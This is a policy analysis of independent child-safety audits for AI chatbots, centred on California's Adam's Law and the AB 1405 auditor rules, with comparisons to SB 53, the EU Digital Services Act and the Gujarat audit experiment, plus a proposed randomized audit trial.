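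Pooled funding looks affordable. A levy of one cent a year for each weekly user would raise $12 million from ChatGPT alone, which could pay for as many as 12 audits of moderate depth by Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate. The fund would need an independent manager, because a committee of developers could cut off an auditor whose findings it disliked as easily as a single developer could. Government funding has a similar weakness if officials want to protect a favored domestic company.

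Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. A pure lottery would do that, but a public body could give more assignments to auditors whose findings held up in back-checks, so they would compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing clients. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar system, in which a public board would assign credit rating agencies to new securities. The final law only required a study, and regulators never created the system. A lottery for AI audits would also need separate lists for different subjects, because with so few qualified evaluators it might otherwise send a hacking specialist to assess a companion app.

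Rotating auditors seems the weakest remedy by itself. Gujarat already had rotation, and its auditors still reported false readings. Rotation also takes longer for AI than for a factory, because a new team may need months to understand a company's systems.

Using several evaluators is more promising if they work and publish separately, since readers could then compare a lenient report with a critical one. It is less useful when each evaluator sees a different part of the company, as OpenAI's four do. Disclosure is easier to arrange. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluations report who the auditors are, among other context, because even rigorous tests can mislead if companies influence what gets published. Readers would at least know to be cautious about Accenture's report on Anthropic, but they still wouldn't have a more independent one.

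The Gujarat package is the best starting point for consumer chatbots because it is the only one here backed by experimental evidence. The law would have to add publication rights. It would also have to guarantee access, because a chatbot company can hide its logs from an auditor more easily than a factory can hide its chimney.

### A trial for chatbot audits

Governments could repeat the Gujarat experiment with chatbots. There are too few frontier developers for this, but many companies make companion apps and other products built on those developers' models. Half of these companies would choose and pay their auditors. The other half would be assigned auditors by lottery, and a common fund would pay them. Every auditor would use the same tests and report the same measures, such as how often the product failed to direct a suicidal user to help.

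A separate team would repeat a random fifth of the tests in both groups, without knowing how each company had got its auditor and before an update changed the product. The main result would be the share of products that failed the repeat test after an auditor had passed them. If false passes fell from 29% to 6%, about as much as false readings did in Gujarat, a trial would need roughly 42 retested products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Retesting one product in five would therefore require about 420 audited products in total, so a smaller trial would have to retest them all.

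With more products, the trial could test each way of hiring an auditor with and without the prospect of back-checks, making four groups. The researchers would retest products in every group, but only half of the auditors would face a penalty for a false pass. This would show whether rechecking alone keeps auditors honest, in which case companies could go on choosing them. Six months later, testers with ordinary accounts could measure whether the products had become safer. The companies that volunteered would probably not be representative, so the trial would work best as part of a compulsory scheme, such as California's child safety audits.

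The large developers would need a different design. A regulator could divide the audit of ChatGPT into dozens of separate checks, such as how it handles parental alerts and long conversations about delusions, and randomly give each check to either OpenAI's chosen auditor or an assigned one. Under the regulator's supervision, the company could also plant known faults in a test version and see which auditors reported them.

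## What the law requires, and California's chatbot audit in detail

Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on September 10, 2026, is the first American law to require independent child safety audits, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Most other laws that bind the big chatbot companies target larger and rarer harms.

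| Law | Who is bound | Harms that count | Who checks | What is published | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | The developer | Safety framework, report on each new model | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | The developer, under state supervision | Safety framework | January 2027 |
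| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Safety framework | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Mainly "systemic" risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control | The developer, sometimes outside evaluators, and the EU's AI Office | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | August 2025 |
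| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Illegal content, harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and others | A yearly independent auditor, the European Commission, approved researchers | Risk assessments and audit reports, with redactions | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| Australia's online safety codes | Online services, including companion chatbots | Children's exposure to sexual content and to material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | The company, under the eSafety Commissioner | No audit report | March 2026 |

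The three state laws don't cover everyday harm to chatbot users. Under SB 53, as under the proposed FRONTIER Act, only a very large single incident counts as catastrophic, so a series of separate suicides wouldn't qualify. The New York and Illinois laws take much the same approach. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, but an auditor could complete one without reading any chatbot conversations with teenagers.

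The EU's AI Act goes a little further by banning AI that manipulates people, or exploits a vulnerability such as their age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. But it doesn't require chatbot companies to hire outsiders to look for such harm, and the outside evaluators in the code of practice deal with systemic risks. Australia's codes directly address children's use of chatbots, and the regulator can seek large fines, but the codes also rely on companies to check themselves.

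### SB 53 after its first year

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a frontier model, they must also disclose their risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators took part in them, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A developer can therefore comply by disclosing that no outsider took part. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists whistleblower protections among the law's main features.

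The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes the law's narrowness because it leaves companies room to experiment. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, takes a position between these. It calls SB 53 a critical first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. In the report's account, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. That verification still needs a lot of work. The report recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make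 sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats some basic choices as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

There is little public evidence yet on whether developers follow their frameworks. California will publish its first anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027. The people who can judge whether developers comply also change jobs often. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

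### Whether Europe's audit of ChatGPT covers the chat

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. It is the first chatbot with this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. By January 2027, OpenAI must meet duties that include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental and physical well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. An outside auditor will check its compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of its global revenue.

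On paper this covers more than Adam's Law does, because it protects adults too. But the Commission designated ChatGPT because it can search the web, and many conversations never involve a search. If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for the nearest crisis centre and it looks one up, the Act clearly applies. If the teenager then spends two hours explaining why they want to die, and ChatGPT answers without searching, OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover that part of the conversation.

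Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is an open question whether OpenAI's duties cover the chat function. The Act requires a company to assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages, which is a less helpful precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued for designating ChatGPT three years earlier, so they aren't looking for reasons to narrow the decision. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show how the company interprets its duties.

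The designation also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. A team of psychiatrists could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT refers suicidal users to help. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which won't help them much because the conversations are private.

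OpenAI will have to follow both European laws. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) warns that their duties don't fully match, so a safety document that satisfies the AI Act may leave out much of what the Digital Services Act requires.

### Who has to follow Adam's Law

The law applies to operators of companion chatbots in California. It keeps the state's broad definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what the chatbot can do. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) names ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose products that can also be companion chatbots.

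An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Phone apps will mostly rely on an age bracket that the operating system passes on. For chatbots used in a web browser, the attorney general has proposed rules that would accept methods such as facial age estimation or an identity document, but not a user's own statement of their age.

Operators that let children in then have many duties, most of which start on July 1, 2027. By default, a child's account will have no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, except that operators can turn memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if they add certain safeguards. Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, flattering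 a child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. This law deals more directly than any other in the table with the ways a chatbot can harm someone over months of ordinary use.

An operator that excludes minors must check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from the audit and nearly all the other requirements. Anthropic is in this category because it doesn't allow users under 18. A 16-year-old who gets past the age check will be using a chatbot that no child safety auditor has examined.

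Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year don't need an audit until 2032, though they still have to assess risks and meet the law's other requirements for protecting children. The exemption is probably the law's biggest gap, because dedicated companion apps tend to come from small companies. In the study that JCOTS described, those apps were far worse than general assistants at referring teenagers in crisis to help. Until 2032, the audits will mostly cover the general assistants.

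### One audit cycle

Suppose that in 2030 a large company wants to give its chatbot a warmer, more expressive voice, and teenagers will be able to use it. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out what has to happen.

The company first assesses the risk to children. It summarises its tests for four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and name any child safety experts who helped it develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found. The law sets no pass mark. The company must publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

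If the assessment shows that the new voice increases the risk to children, an independent auditor must complete an audit before the company releases it. If it doesn't, the company can release the voice immediately and wait for its next regular audit. This gives the company a reason to test less thoroughly, since finding a problem brings an audit and a delay. A company that missed a risk by honest mistake could also release the voice without an audit first. OpenAI's launch tests for the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 generally looked good, so a similar assessment would probably not have triggered an audit.

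Chatbots already on the market need their first audit by January 1, 2029, and later ones need one before launch. Both then need an audit at least every two years. The requirement to audit riskier changes seems to apply only after the first audit, so until then a company can release such a change after assessing and reducing the risks itself.

The auditor gets all the documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe the company's policies, how it reduced the risks, how it tested whether those measures worked, and any material departures from the law. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility for them.

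Few people will read the whole report:

| Reader | What they receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The full report | When the auditor finishes |
| The attorney general | The company's summary of the main findings, which an officer confirms is accurate | 30 business days after the company gets the report |
| The public | A high-level summary on the company's website | 90 days after the company gets the report |
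| The attorney general, "for cause" | The full report, with redactions for trade secrets and privacy | 30 business days after asking |

The attorney general can use the full report to enforce the law but must otherwise keep it confidential. The "for cause" requirement is awkward because the best evidence of cause may be in the report itself. The attorney general will have some other sources, including a public complaint system that must open by January 2028 and tests by groups like Common Sense Media. Still, a company that writes a bland summary of an unfavorable audit has a fair chance of keeping the details private.

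### Penalties

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently failed to give 2,000 suicidal children a crisis referral could owe $10 million. Penalties for a missed audit are harder to predict because the law doesn't define "affected". If a court decided that a missed audit affected all of a chatbot's 500,000 child users in the state, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for a negligent violation and $7.5 billion for an intentional one. If the court treated it as a paperwork failure that affected no particular child, the penalty could be close to zero.

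A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. The National Law Review lists the duties that can support such a suit, which include the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on what the chatbot may say. The audit isn't among them, so a family couldn't sue simply because a company skipped it. A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years, which could help families a good deal.

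### Which version of the audit rules applies

The statute contains two versions of section 21814, which sets out the audit. The first applies only if AB 1405, the bill creating a registry of AI auditors, does not become law and take effect by January 1, 2027. Otherwise, the second applies. According to the text published by CalMatters, the secretary of state chaptered AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, which made it law. California laws normally take effect the following January 1, so the second version should apply.

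The two versions differ on auditor independence. The first would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and the report to list the auditor's conflicts of interest. It would also have banned any payment that depended on the results and barred the company from influencing the auditor's decisions. The second version leaves out these requirements because AB 1405 has its own rules for auditors.

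Some of those rules are good. An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it would probably struggle to qualify as Anthropic's auditor, if Anthropic needed one. An auditor also can't assess systems it helped build, or assign anyone who worked for the company in the past 12 months in a role the audit covers. It must state in its report what it couldn't examine and any important gaps in its access, so a company that withholds records risks having that disclosed, though mostly in material that only the company will read.

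AB 1405 requires a signed statement that the auditor followed the rules, but the statement doesn't have to be signed under penalty of perjury. It doesn't expressly ban payment tied to results either, though the general rule on financial interests would probably cover it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead.

AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors, but the state has until January 1, 2029 to open the registry, and auditors don't have to register before then. The first child safety audits are due by the same date, so a company that gets its audit done in 2028 could apparently hire an unregistered auditor who isn't subject to those rules. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but without the first version of section 21814, it barely defines that term. The state could close most of this gap by opening the registry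 a year early.

### What the earlier drafts required

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. He thought the bill might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots, and promised to work on a replacement. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*. Child safety and civil society groups criticised the measure and argued that the legislature should handle the matter. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted their campaign, and legislators built SB 1119 on the measure's framework.

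| | Ballot measure | Bill in spring and June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Yearly | Yearly | Every two years, and before some riskier changes |
| Who sets the rules for auditors | Attorney general | Attorney general | Mostly AB 1405 |
| Auditor tests the chatbot through its own accounts | Required | Left to the attorney general's rules | Not mentioned |
| Who gets the full report | Attorney general | Attorney general | The company, unless the attorney general has cause |

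The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes other features of the spring bill that the final law omits. Approved researchers could have studied the audit reports under confidentiality agreements, and the attorney general would have published a yearly account of all the audits, with compliance rates and common faults. The bill also required companies to consider data from actual use when they assessed risks, whereas the final law only requires them to summarise their evaluations. Most of the stronger audit terms were still in the bill on June 25, so legislators removed them during the last two months of the session.

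The final law is stronger in some ways. It requires riskier changes to be audited before release, when a yearly audit could have come 11 months too late. Legislators also added to the list of things a chatbot shouldn't do to a child, including simulating romance and encouraging emotional reliance. The ballot measure had defined severe harm as significant physical injury, which would have left out most psychological harm. But over the summer, California also made it harder for outsiders to find out whether chatbots comply.

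### How the companies negotiated

OpenAI took part in the talks through Ann O'Leary, a vice president for global policy. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that people familiar with the negotiations called them intense at times but wouldn't identify the most contentious points. OpenAI said its role was to explain to legislators how its models work and how chatbots differ from social media. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic secured the exemption for companies that exclude minors. Forlini describes these companies as not having to abide by the law, which is slightly too strong, because they must still check users' ages.

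O'Leary said OpenAI was happy to support the result and expected it to set the standard for protecting young users. A year earlier, the company had argued against state AI laws and backed the idea of a federal moratorium on them.

There is little evidence that OpenAI weakened the audit. The company had co-sponsored a ballot measure with yearly audits and compulsory test accounts. Other participants had clearer reasons to want the changes. The Chamber coalition had asked legislators to define the audit rather than leave it to the attorney general, and the legislators did roughly that. The American Innovators Network complained that the bill would cost startups disproportionately, and the final law exempts smaller companies from audits. The talks were private, so neither fact proves who asked for what.

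### The free speech objection

FIRE, an American free speech group, believes much of the law is unconstitutional. *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* compares the law with a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. FIRE argues that a chatbot's answers reflect its developer's choices about what to express, and that minors have a right to receive those answers. It also asks who decides how much praise is excessive.

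An auditor would also struggle with that last question. An auditor can check whether a chatbot offered a crisis line, but reasonable people may disagree about whether "that's a brilliant essay" is too much praise for a 13-year-old's decent essay. The objection is weaker against the audit, the time limits and the ban on selling children's data, which don't depend on what the chatbot says. If a court struck down the rule on flattery, the rest of the law could survive because legislators made its provisions severable. Auditors would then have less to check, and one of the few legal limits on flattery, which users seem to like, would be gone.

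### What a clean audit would prove

Suppose a company passes its audit after the auditor finds a written crisis protocol, staff who follow it, and a test in which the chatbot referred 96% of simulated suicidal teenagers to a hotline. The auditor can confirm from the documents that the company ran this test, but the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat it, open an account as a 14-year-old or read a sample of real conversations. The audit checks the company's controls, and children could still be harmed while those controls operate exactly as described.

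Adam's Law gives auditors little access even by current standards. It guarantees them only documents, while Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level includes testing several versions of a system and talking to a few key staff. An auditor could still open a few hundred test accounts, and a good one would, but a company can choose an auditor who doesn't. The company also pays the auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false readings, and nobody has to recheck the auditor's work.

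Starting in July 2027, California's earlier chatbot law will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will post the data online. The count won't show how many users needed a referral but didn't get one. An auditor with access to conversation logs could estimate that number, but it isn't clear that "documentation" includes logs.

The state could fix part of this without another law. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, adopt further professional standards for auditors. The agency could require chatbot auditors to test the live product through ordinary accounts, as the ballot measure would have done, and to report how often the product failed. It could do less to change who reads the report, because Adam's Law leaves the company to write the summaries.
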